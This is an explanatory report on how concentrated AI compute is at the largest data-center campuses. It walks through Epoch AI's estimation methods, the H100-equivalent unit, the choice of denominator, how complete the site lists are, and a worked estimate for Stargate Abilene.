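# How much frontier AI training compute sits at the largest data-center campuses

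## What is being measured?

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, and they keep a sizeable share of those chips at a few very large data-center campuses. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has one in Memphis, Tennessee, named Colossus 2. Amazon has another in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose chips serve the AI developer Anthropic. Concentration matters because a government could more easily inspect or protect most of the world's AI capacity if it were at ten sites rather than a thousand.

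No company or government publishes an official count of the compute at the largest campuses. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI. As of early December 2026, they imply that the five largest campuses hold very roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, meaning the combined processing capacity of chips specialized for AI, excluding ordinary servers at the same sites. Nobody has published a figure for training alone, the work that produces a model.

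The one-tenth figure depends on where one campus ends and the next begins, on the unit of capacity, and most of all on the total used as the denominator.

### Campuses, buildings and clusters

An AI campus consists of large server halls with a lot of machinery outside. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators (mostly diesel), and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Some campuses also have their own gas turbines, usually because the chips arrive before the grid connection is ready.

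Epoch AI defines a site as one or more nearby buildings that run hardware specialized for AI and share either a chip owner or a facility operator. It sets no hard limit on the distance between buildings but gives less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings need not be networked together, so a site may not operate as a single computer.

A campus may be a single cluster, which is a group of chips connected by a network. Developers who train a large model need a fast network because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. Crusoe (2025), the company that built the campus OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, described eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power, each designed to hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a single network. By that description, each building is a cluster. The trade publication Converge Digest reported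 that the finished complex will connect hundreds of thousands of chips on one network, which would make the whole campus a cluster. Epoch's total for the site is the same in either case, so it gives an upper limit on the size of the largest cluster there but doesn't show whether anyone has built one that large.

In the documentation for one of its older databases, Epoch AI uses "cluster" for any large collection of AI chips on a continuous campus, and "AI supercomputer" only for those with high-bandwidth links between the chips.

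A campus usually involves several companies. At Abilene, Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Abilene's capacity would count as Oracle's in a tally by owner, but as OpenAI's in a tally of the compute available to frontier developers.

### Power: three figures for one site

News reports mostly give a campus's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts, often without specifying whether the figure is IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, which includes servers, network gear and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Dividing facility power capacity by IT power capacity gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness).

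In Epoch AI's records, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power on 24 March 2026, when two buildings were running. This gives a peak PUE (facility power divided by IT power) of 1.4, which is Epoch's default assumption. Epoch assumes 1.2 for Amazon, Google and other hyperscalers, the large technology companies that own most AI chips.

Engineers more often quote ordinary PUE, which compares average energy use over a period. It tends to be a little lower than a peak figure, which has to allow for the hottest days, when cooling uses the most power. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

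AI chips use less than half of a campus's power. Using the specifications of an Nvidia GB200 system, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, by a further 1.14 to get the power of all IT equipment, and by 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility, for a combined factor of 2.44. Out of every 100 watts of facility capacity, about 41 go to the chips, 31 to the rest of the IT equipment, and 29 to cooling and other overhead (figures are rounded).

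Whether a site counts as a gigawatt campus can depend on how its power is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five campuses would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. By early December 2026, only Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) and New Carlisle (1,037 MW) had passed 1 GW of IT power. Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which is about 1,150 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, so it passed the threshold only by the facility measure. These figures are all capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance.

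### Compute: the H100-equivalent

Megawatts are a poor measure of computing, since newer chips do more work per watt and designs differ from company to company. Epoch therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For a chip, or for a whole campus:

H100e = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

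The divisor is the H100's rated speed for dense 8-bit operations. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, which is less precise but faster than longer formats. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs now use it. "Dense" means without sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's data sheets usually list speeds with sparsity, which doubles the figure. Most work gets no benefit from it, so Epoch halves the H100's listed 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to get the divisor.

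Google's TPUv7 can perform roughly 4,600 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so Epoch AI counts it as 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. For older chips that don't support 8-bit formats, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

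The same division works for a campus. Epoch AI put Abilene's two running buildings at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second in March 2026, or 254,674 H100e. This figure also clarifies Crusoe's announcement, which promised 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building. An NVL72 is a server with 72 of these chips, so a literal reading would put 3.6 million chips in each building. If Crusoe instead meant 50,000 individual chips per building, the two buildings would total 253,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip, within 1% of Epoch's figure. Epoch warns in a note on its methods that companies that write this way usually mean individual chips.

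Campuses rank differently by power than by compute. New Carlisle, Indiana, is the second-largest campus by IT power, with 1,037 MW, but the third-largest by compute, with 818,000 H100e. Abilene, Texas, has about a fifth less IT power but more compute, with 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle, where Amazon installed Trainium2 chips, therefore has roughly 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. As a result, the same list of sites has different shares of the world's AI power and AI compute.

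### Paper speed and useful speed

An H100e figure measures how much arithmetic the chips could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. That never happens, because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in a large cluster it also has to wait for results from other chips. The figure also doesn't reflect differences in memory between chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both count as exactly 1 H100e. According to the think tank IFP, they have the same logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), but the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at running finished models.

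In practice, training uses far less than the chips' peak arithmetic. Engineers track this as model FLOP utilization, the fraction of peak arithmetic that goes into the model. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, was getting about 11 percent, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. That looks low even for the field. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training at two Chinese developers.

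Much of this cancels out in a share, though. If every site in the world ran at a quarter of its rated speed, the five largest would hold the same fraction as before. The share is distorted only if the largest campuses differ systematically from the rest, and there is some reason to think they might. According to a November 2026 item on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times over a year, while its estimated capacity to run AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. Newer chips have evidently improved in ways that H100e doesn't measure. Campuses that filled up with the latest Nvidia hardware in 2026 may therefore hold a larger share of the world's capacity for running agents than their H100e suggests, though New Carlisle, with its older Trainium2 chips, probably doesn't.

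### A share of what?

The top-k share is a fraction. Rank the campuses by AI compute, add up the k largest, and divide by a stated total:

top-k share = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) ÷ D

C₁ is the compute of the largest campus, C₂ is the compute of the second largest, and D is the denominator used to calculate each campus's share. Most confusion about concentration comes from the choice of D, which can be defined in at least three ways.

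**All operational AI compute** covers every AI chip in service worldwide, for any user or purpose, including recommending videos and choosing advertisements. Chips take time to install after they are sold, so operational compute is smaller than the compute chipmakers have delivered. When Epoch launched its database in November 2025, it put the 13 American sites then listed at about 15 percent of delivered compute. Their share of operational compute would have been higher.

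**Compute used by frontier developers** is a smaller total. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five of these companies and divisions, the ones it believes have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It counts the compute each one uses, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google owns many chips that DeepMind doesn't use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether a developer's total should include compute that another company uses to run its models, such as when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change a developer's total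 by 10 to 25 percent.

**Compute used for training** is smaller again, and much harder to pin down, because developers use the same chips for several kinds of work:

- Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and the final training run is the one that yields the model a company releases.
- Research experiments are the trial runs, tests of new methods and abandoned models that come before it.
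- Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

People often say "training" when they mean training and experiments together, which makes a large difference. Denain and Wu attribute only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 to final training runs. Inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and development used the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies rarely disclose such splits, and never by campus. The split can also change, since the same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next. A training share therefore has to be given for a period of time, while capacity can be measured on a single day.

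A hypothetical example with three large campuses shows how much the answers can differ. The figures are in thousands of H100e, and the last column is the average amount used for final training runs over one year.

| | All AI compute | Used by frontier developers | Used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus A | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Campus B | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Campus C | 200 | 0 | 0 |
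| Everywhere else | 8,800 | 3,000 | 200 |
| World | 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| **Top-three share** | **12%** | **25%** | **50%** |

Every column starts from the same campuses and hardware. Campus C drops out of the second column because its owner uses the chips to rank advertisements, and campus B drops out of the third because it only does inference. When the denominator is narrowed, the numerator has to be narrowed too. Dividing all 1,200 at the three campuses by the developers' 4,000 would give 30 percent, but that would count C's advertising chips as frontier compute.

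If the developer at campus A moved its training run to smaller sites and used A to serve customers instead, the training share would fall to zero. If all the world's final training runs moved into A, which has room for them, the training share would be 100 percent. In both cases the first two shares would stay at 12 and 25 percent, and satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling units.

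## Who has counted the large AI sites, and how complete are the lists?

Until 2025 nobody had published a comprehensive list of the world's large AI sites. The most obvious source, a supercomputer ranking called the Top500 that began in 1993, contains only machines whose owners choose to enter them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that cloud companies seldom enter theirs because the ranking's test takes up expensive hardware that could be training models or serving customers. Chinese owners stopped reporting in 2022. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI performance. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle get similar scores, yet Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit work.

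### About 500 clusters from news searches

Pilz and colleagues, three of whom were affiliated with Epoch AI, built their own list of "AI supercomputers", which they defined as systems of AI chips on one continuous campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest such system at the time. They also considered grouping chips by distance, such as within two or five miles, but they rarely knew a system's exact location.

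The researchers used software for most of the search. It ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025 and returned more than 20,000 websites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then extracted the name of every system and any chip count. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They found more in the Top500, in the results of MLPerf (a speed test for AI hardware) and in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and two analysts searched in Chinese. The Top500 usually gives the number of processor cores, so the researchers divided by the cores per chip to get the number of chips.

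The dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus some older ones. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from better chips. Power use and hardware cost each roughly doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's first Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about 300 MW of power and hardware worth about $7 billion. Companies owned about 80 percent of the performance in the dataset, up from 40 percent in 2019. The United States hosted about 75 percent and China 15 percent.

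Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. One of their checks was to compare the chips in the dataset, about 1.2 million, with the 10 to 13 million that manufacturers seemed to have produced. The gaps were very uneven:

| Chip type | Share of production in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | about 18% |
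| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | about 2% |

Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, and publicity about a customer's new system helps their sales. Google installs its TPUs in its own buildings and gains little by describing more than a few of them. Coverage was just as uneven by company, at 43 percent of Meta's chips, about 20 percent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. For Amazon, the paper gives 10 percent in its summary but zero in its detailed table.

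### Good enough for a trend, too thin for a ranking

A dataset with gaps like these can still give about the right growth rate if it captures a similar fraction of the big systems every year. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend line to June 2026 and got a leading system of about 500,000 H100e. In a June 2026 analysis of record-holding sites, Epoch AI put the leader, Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, at about 760,000 H100e at the end of May. The forecast was a third too low, which is reasonably close for a dataset missing at least four-fifths of the capacity. However, Prometheus is a whole campus and may not be a single system.

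An estimate of the ten largest systems' share is much less reliable. The dataset held roughly 1.1 million H100e in March 2025, so Colossus was about 18 percent of it. If the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, Colossus's true share was about 2 to 4 percent. An outside estimate of the world total would correct that error, but the researchers still could not have known whether the ten largest systems they found were the ten largest in existence.

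The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues probably missed some of the largest sites. Its leading system for June 2024 was a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s. Epoch AI later put Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, at about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, more than three times as large. It also put a single Microsoft site, Project Osmium, at about 150,000 H100 equivalents in March 2025, more than the 118,000 H100s that Pilz and colleagues had found across all of Microsoft. They warned that adding one system could change the picture significantly, so they published no breakdown by company or chip type.

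Epoch AI maintained the dataset under a new name, GPU Clusters, and last updated it in March 2026. It now labels the dataset deprecated and sends readers to a newer database. The old file is still free to download, but the researchers removed names from the Chinese entries and rounded their figures to one digit. They did this to protect their sources, because some Chinese web pages had vanished or turned into malware after Western reports cited them.

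### Epoch's site-by-site database

For the newer database, now called AI Data Centers, Epoch's researchers estimate each campus's power and chips from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI, the database's 13 American sites held about 2.5 million H100e when it launched on 4 November 2025, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

Epoch AI has enlarged the list several times since. Its *AI Data Centers* (2026) had 75 entries in early August, and *AI data centers*, an index of its work on the subject, gives 86 for mid-September. The July figures below are from Liang's (2026) *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES.

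| Date | Sites listed | Estimated coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | about 15% of chips delivered | Epoch AI |
| 31 March 2026 | not given | 26% | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% | Liang |
| 4 August 2026 | 75 | not given | Epoch AI |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% | Epoch AI |
| Late November 2026 | 99 | not given | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | not given | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) | Epoch AI |

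The first percentage isn't quite comparable with the others because it is a share of delivered rather than operational compute. For March 2026, Epoch assumed that chips take three months to enter service, so it divided the 5.2 million H100e operating at its sites by the 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025. This difference in method makes the rise from 15 to 26 percent look somewhat bigger than it was.

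The figures behind the July row also seem inconsistent. Liang writes that the sites represented about 12 million H100e and 27 percent of deployed AI compute, which would put the world total at about 44 million H100e, more than twice what Epoch had counted as sold by the end of 2025. Most likely, only the 12 million figure includes sites still under construction.

Coverage rose by 17 percentage points between July and September, more than construction alone can explain. The world's AI compute was growing about 2.6 times a year, or very roughly 20 percent over those two months or so. Even if every new chip had gone to a listed site, coverage would have reached only about 40 percent. The rest must have come from adding sites that were already running, or from revised estimates. Because much of the rise reflects Epoch's search effort, it is not evidence that AI compute is moving to the largest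 campuses.

The latest interval for the listed sites' share of the world's operational AI compute is very wide, from 30 to 79 percent.

### What gets onto the list

Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes sites that will have roughly 100 MW of IT power once complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States so that the list isn't too heavily American. With the chips at New Carlisle or Abilene, 100 MW would be about 80,000 to 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI's older dataset, described in *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), required the equivalent of only 1,000 H100s for a system that opened after 2024.

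Most of the listed sites came into service in 2024 or later, because Epoch wants buildings designed for AI, though it makes some exceptions. It also includes unfinished sites if construction has begun and the project is likely to be completed, which in practice means looking two or three years ahead. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which displays Epoch's data, showed 96 sites in the database on 18 November 2026, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction.

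The researchers get their leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. They already knew about Abilene from the GPU Clusters work. They learned of a campus called Goodnight from Aterio, another organization that tracks data centers, and of Amazon's Mississippi sites from a New York Times article. For the Mississippi sites they had only the name of a county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at Amazon's campus in Indiana. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus campus, they also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

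This approach works best for sites that people talk about. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute.

### Are the biggest ones there?

An incomplete list is enough to calculate the five largest campuses' share of AI compute, because the numerator covers only those five and the denominator comes from chip sales. The database could be missing half of the world's AI compute without affecting the result, as long as no missing site is larger than the fifth-largest site listed.

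In its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI judged that there were unlikely to be many sites larger than the ones it had identified. But it thought that it might have missed a large site abroad, and that its history of record-holding sites since August 2024 probably had at least one gap.

The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, by Epoch's later estimate. This made it level with both Colossus sites for fourth place in the world. The database had launched less than three months earlier with 13 sites, all of them American, so a top-five or top-ten share calculated from that list would have left out the Malaysian campus.

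China is a more obvious place to look for missing sites. Only three of the 60-odd sites listed in July were there, according to Liang. Epoch AI has examined one Chinese site in a separate report, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and reported in November 2026 that it has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. One site can't show whether larger ones are missing, but a Chinese campus would have to be about seven times as large as Horinger to reach the world's top five.

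The order of the known sites also changes quickly. The June analysis put Prometheus at about 760,000 H100e. In an earlier November version of its data page, Epoch AI left Prometheus out of the top five by compute, although the fifth site had only 637,000, so it must have lowered its estimate after June. Later that month, it listed Prometheus fourth with 770,000 and had raised Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000. The top-five share could therefore differ noticeably between the beginning and end of November, even with no new campus on the list.

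### Commercial trackers and other counts

Several companies sell data on the same buildings. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, has a model of about 5,000 facilities. The Information, a technology news outlet, has a database of AI supercomputers for its subscribers, and the research firm Omdia tracks shipments of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues noted that such products usually come without their methods or sources, and that they contain little historical data because they are mainly meant to inform current business decisions. SemiAnalysis's model is probably the best independent check on Epoch's ranking, but outsiders can't use it to recalculate a top-ten share without paying.

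The Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, counts proposed sites. Its *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) lists 84 new proposals worldwide in the first half of 2026, each for more than 100 MW. Power shortages, supply problems or local opposition may stop some of them, but they hint at where future sites will be. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) puts North America's share of the power in those proposals at 64 percent, down from 80 percent in 2025, and the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa at 21 percent, up from 14 percent. If these projects go ahead, there will be more large sites outside the United States that a database of mostly American sites could miss.

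BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts data centers under construction. Arnold (2026) reported in *AI data center build advances at full speed* that there were 831 such sites at the end of September 2025, with just over 23 GW of IT capacity in total. The average was about 28 MW per site, far below Epoch's threshold. Many of these sites have nothing to do with AI, but the average gives some idea of how many small sites a search for the largest ones would miss.

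| List | What it counts | Method | Extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | Clusters on one campus, some as small as 1,000 H100e | Automated web search, then manual checks | 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025 | Free download, Chinese entries anonymous |
| AI Data Centers (Epoch AI) | Campuses, mostly 100 MW or more when complete | Satellite images, permits, company statements | 46% of AI compute in December 2026 | Free download |
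| SemiAnalysis | Data-center facilities | Largely undisclosed | About 5,000 facilities | Subscribers |
| Uptime Institute | Proposed sites above 100 MW | Tracking of new proposals | 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026 | Subscribers, with some figures public |
| BloombergNEF (Arnold) | Data centers of all kinds under construction | The firm's own estimates | 831 sites in September 2025 | Some figures public |

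Only Epoch AI's current database has both site-level estimates and free access. Anyone can download it and reuse it with credit, and the calculation behind the coverage figure is also public, so outsiders can spot errors. For example, the data behind the June 2026 chart included a leftover test entry with the same figures as Google's Omaha campus, so adding up the whole file would have counted about 140,000 H100e twice.

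Because Epoch's data is free to access, other sources often repeat its numbers. The map at AIAIAI.FYI, Globaia's interactive chart *The Build-out* and the DIGITIMES article all take their capacity figures from Epoch, so their agreement with Epoch is no evidence that Epoch is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines the buildout separately, and work of that kind could provide a real check if it covered the same campuses.

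## How are a campus's power and chips estimated from outside?

Outsiders can't count the chips in a data center, but satellite images usually show the equipment that removes the chips' heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate a site's power from this cooling equipment, then divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. They check the results against permits and company statements, and at some sites they use these sources in place of one of the steps.

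### Finding and recognizing a site

A news story often names only the town or county of a new data center. If satellite images of the area don't reveal the site, Epoch uses AI tools to search for documents with a more precise address, often a permit. Epoch then buys high-resolution images, or pays for a satellite to take new ones. To count fans, it needs images in which each pixel is 30 cm across or less. It can also use free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which are too coarse to show a fan but are taken often enough to show when a builder cleared the land and when each roof went on.

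An AI data center's cooling units, backup generators and substation look fairly distinctive from above. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Generators stand in a row beside the building, and their exhaust stacks may be visible. Substations in the United States are usually grey slabs covered with boxes and cables, while those in China are often inside buildings, with only the cables showing.

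Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for measuring power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data center. Air can't carry that much heat away, so operators run liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it outside. There, a cooling tower removes the heat by evaporating some of the water, while an air-cooled chiller uses refrigeration and blows outdoor air over its coils. Both are hard to hide because they need a lot of open air.

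### Dating each building

Campuses open one building at a time, so estimating current capacity requires knowing which buildings are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the opening of Abilene's Building 1 to 26 September 2025. A satellite image from that day shows a finished building with cars neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Oracle had begun delivering the chips in June, and Epoch judged that three months was long enough to fill the building. For Building 2, Epoch used the completion date in a state filing, 24 December, because images from mid-January were consistent with it.

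Buildings 3 and 4 were harder to date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted them as running and put the total at about 0.5 million H100e. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, which is only enough for two buildings. Epoch moved the opening of buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May, about five weeks after publication, so its current figure for mid-April is 255,000 H100e, about half the original estimate.

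Some of the most recent dates are extrapolations. Epoch's latest satellite image of Abilene is from late July 2026, when Epoch had not confirmed that buildings 5 to 8 were running. Oracle later said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch counts those two as open from 1 November. It based that date on Building 8 looking in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and on its belief that Building 3 had opened seven months later. Epoch has since revised Building 3's opening date, making the gap eight months, which would put the opening of the last two buildings in late November.

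The same is true of Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts buildings 17 and 18 as open from 19 October 2026, although the latest image, from June, showed unfinished equipment around them. As a rule of thumb, Epoch assumes these buildings open five months after the roof is complete, and it added four months because the equipment was late. Buildings with extrapolated opening dates account for a quarter of Abilene's listed compute and 16 percent of New Carlisle's. Drone video and thermal images can help show whether a building is running, but Epoch has them for only some sites.

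### Reading permits and company statements

Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air-quality permit for them. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. According to Epoch, the plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency generators. Builders often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' total capacity is a reasonable estimate of facility power.

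This works less well at the largest sites, which increasingly have backup for only part of their load. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* describes a 350 MW gas power plant at Abilene that would provide long-term backup instead of diesel, on a campus designed for 1.2 GW. A permit notice from the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, covers five gas turbines of 34.1 MW each, about 170 MW in total. Sizing the campus from the gas plant would underestimate it by a factor of more than three, and sizing it from the five turbines would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

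Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. They are one of the best sources for buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch's power estimate for 14 future buildings at New Carlisle comes from an air permit filed in May 2026. But builders change their plans, and some local governments don't put permits online.

Company statements can be more precise, but it is often unclear what kind of power they refer to. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, on a call with investors in September 2026. He said that Oracle had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, and that across all its sites it had delivered 850 MW, with more than 300,000 chips, since the end of the previous quarter. Dividing the 618 MW by Epoch's chip count for Abilene gives about 2,040 watts per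 chip, while the company-wide figures give up to 2,830 watts. One possible explanation is that only the 850 MW includes cooling.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The capacity of a unit depends on its type and on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter, and the floor space the unit takes up. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The researchers then calculate:

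IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling equipment has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies as well as from the IT equipment, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power. Dividing the capacity by the cooling overhead corrects for this. Cooling capacity is lower than facility power, which also includes the electricity that the cooling equipment uses.

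One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute is one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permit figure equals 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

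But the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. IT power must be below 210 MW, and it could be as low as 175 MW at Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google.

### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips a site has, Epoch can multiply to get the IT power, and it trusts this result more than one from the cooling model. More often it has to work in the other direction:

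Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = chip quantity × H100e per chip

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip. A GB200 server draws 1,833 watts per chip, according to Epoch's documentation on chip users. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 2,090 watts of IT power per chip. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch usually uses the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74, which may not suit a server with a different design.

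The result depends heavily on the type of chip. The table shows what 100 MW of IT power would support under Epoch's assumptions. The TPUv7 row is based on the Lake Mariner site, where Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, lists 125,600 of these Google chips on 210 MW.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per 100 MW | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
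| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 45,000 | 114,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 1,672 W | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Even if a campus's power is known exactly, its compute could still vary twofold depending on which chips it uses. To narrow that range, Epoch uses separate estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200, the chip in GB200 servers.

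Epoch estimated xAI's chip holdings by studying xAI's data centers, and it estimated Amazon's partly in the same way. Using those holdings to decide which chips are at the same data centers would be circular, so Epoch uses only the parts of the ownership data that rest on other evidence. This leaves less evidence for xAI's and Amazon's campuses, which include the two largest in the world by IT power.

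A change in the assumed chips can affect a compute estimate more than a change in estimated power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's data center at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, but now lists a mixture of Huawei models and Nvidia's H20. A week earlier, it had lowered the projected compute of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. It had just named Meta as the site's speculative owner, and it replaced some of the next-generation Nvidia Rubin chips it expected there with older B300s.

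### A worked example: Stargate Abilene

Abilene is a good test because there is so much evidence about it. Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from reported capacities, and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch considered 147 MW the most trustworthy. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per building | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
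| IT power of eight buildings | 105 MW × 8 | 840 MW |
| Number of chips | 840 MW ÷ 2,090 W | 402,000 |
| Compute | 402,000 × 2.53 | 1,017,000 H100e |

Epoch lists Abilene at 1,019,000 H100e, almost exactly the same, but that figure doesn't come from this calculation. According to Epoch's April report on Stargate, it rests on Crusoe's disclosure that each building has 50,000 Nvidia chips. In its change log, Epoch adds 50,400 chips for each new building, exactly 700 cabinets of 72. Eight buildings would have 403,200 chips, or 1,019,000 H100e. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the power estimate isn't fully independent. Epoch chose 147 MW after comparing results that included some from its chip model.

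The power figure can be checked separately from the other inputs. Magouyrk's 618 MW for six buildings is 103 MW per building, which matches the 206 MW that Crusoe had given for the capacity opening in 2025. Epoch lowered its total for the finished campus from 843 to 824 MW in late October, so its earlier estimate was about 2 percent too high. Neither company labels its figure as IT power, but the chip count suggests that both figures are. Fifty thousand GB200 chips need about 104 MW of IT power. If a building's 103 MW also had to cover cooling, it could power only about 35,000.

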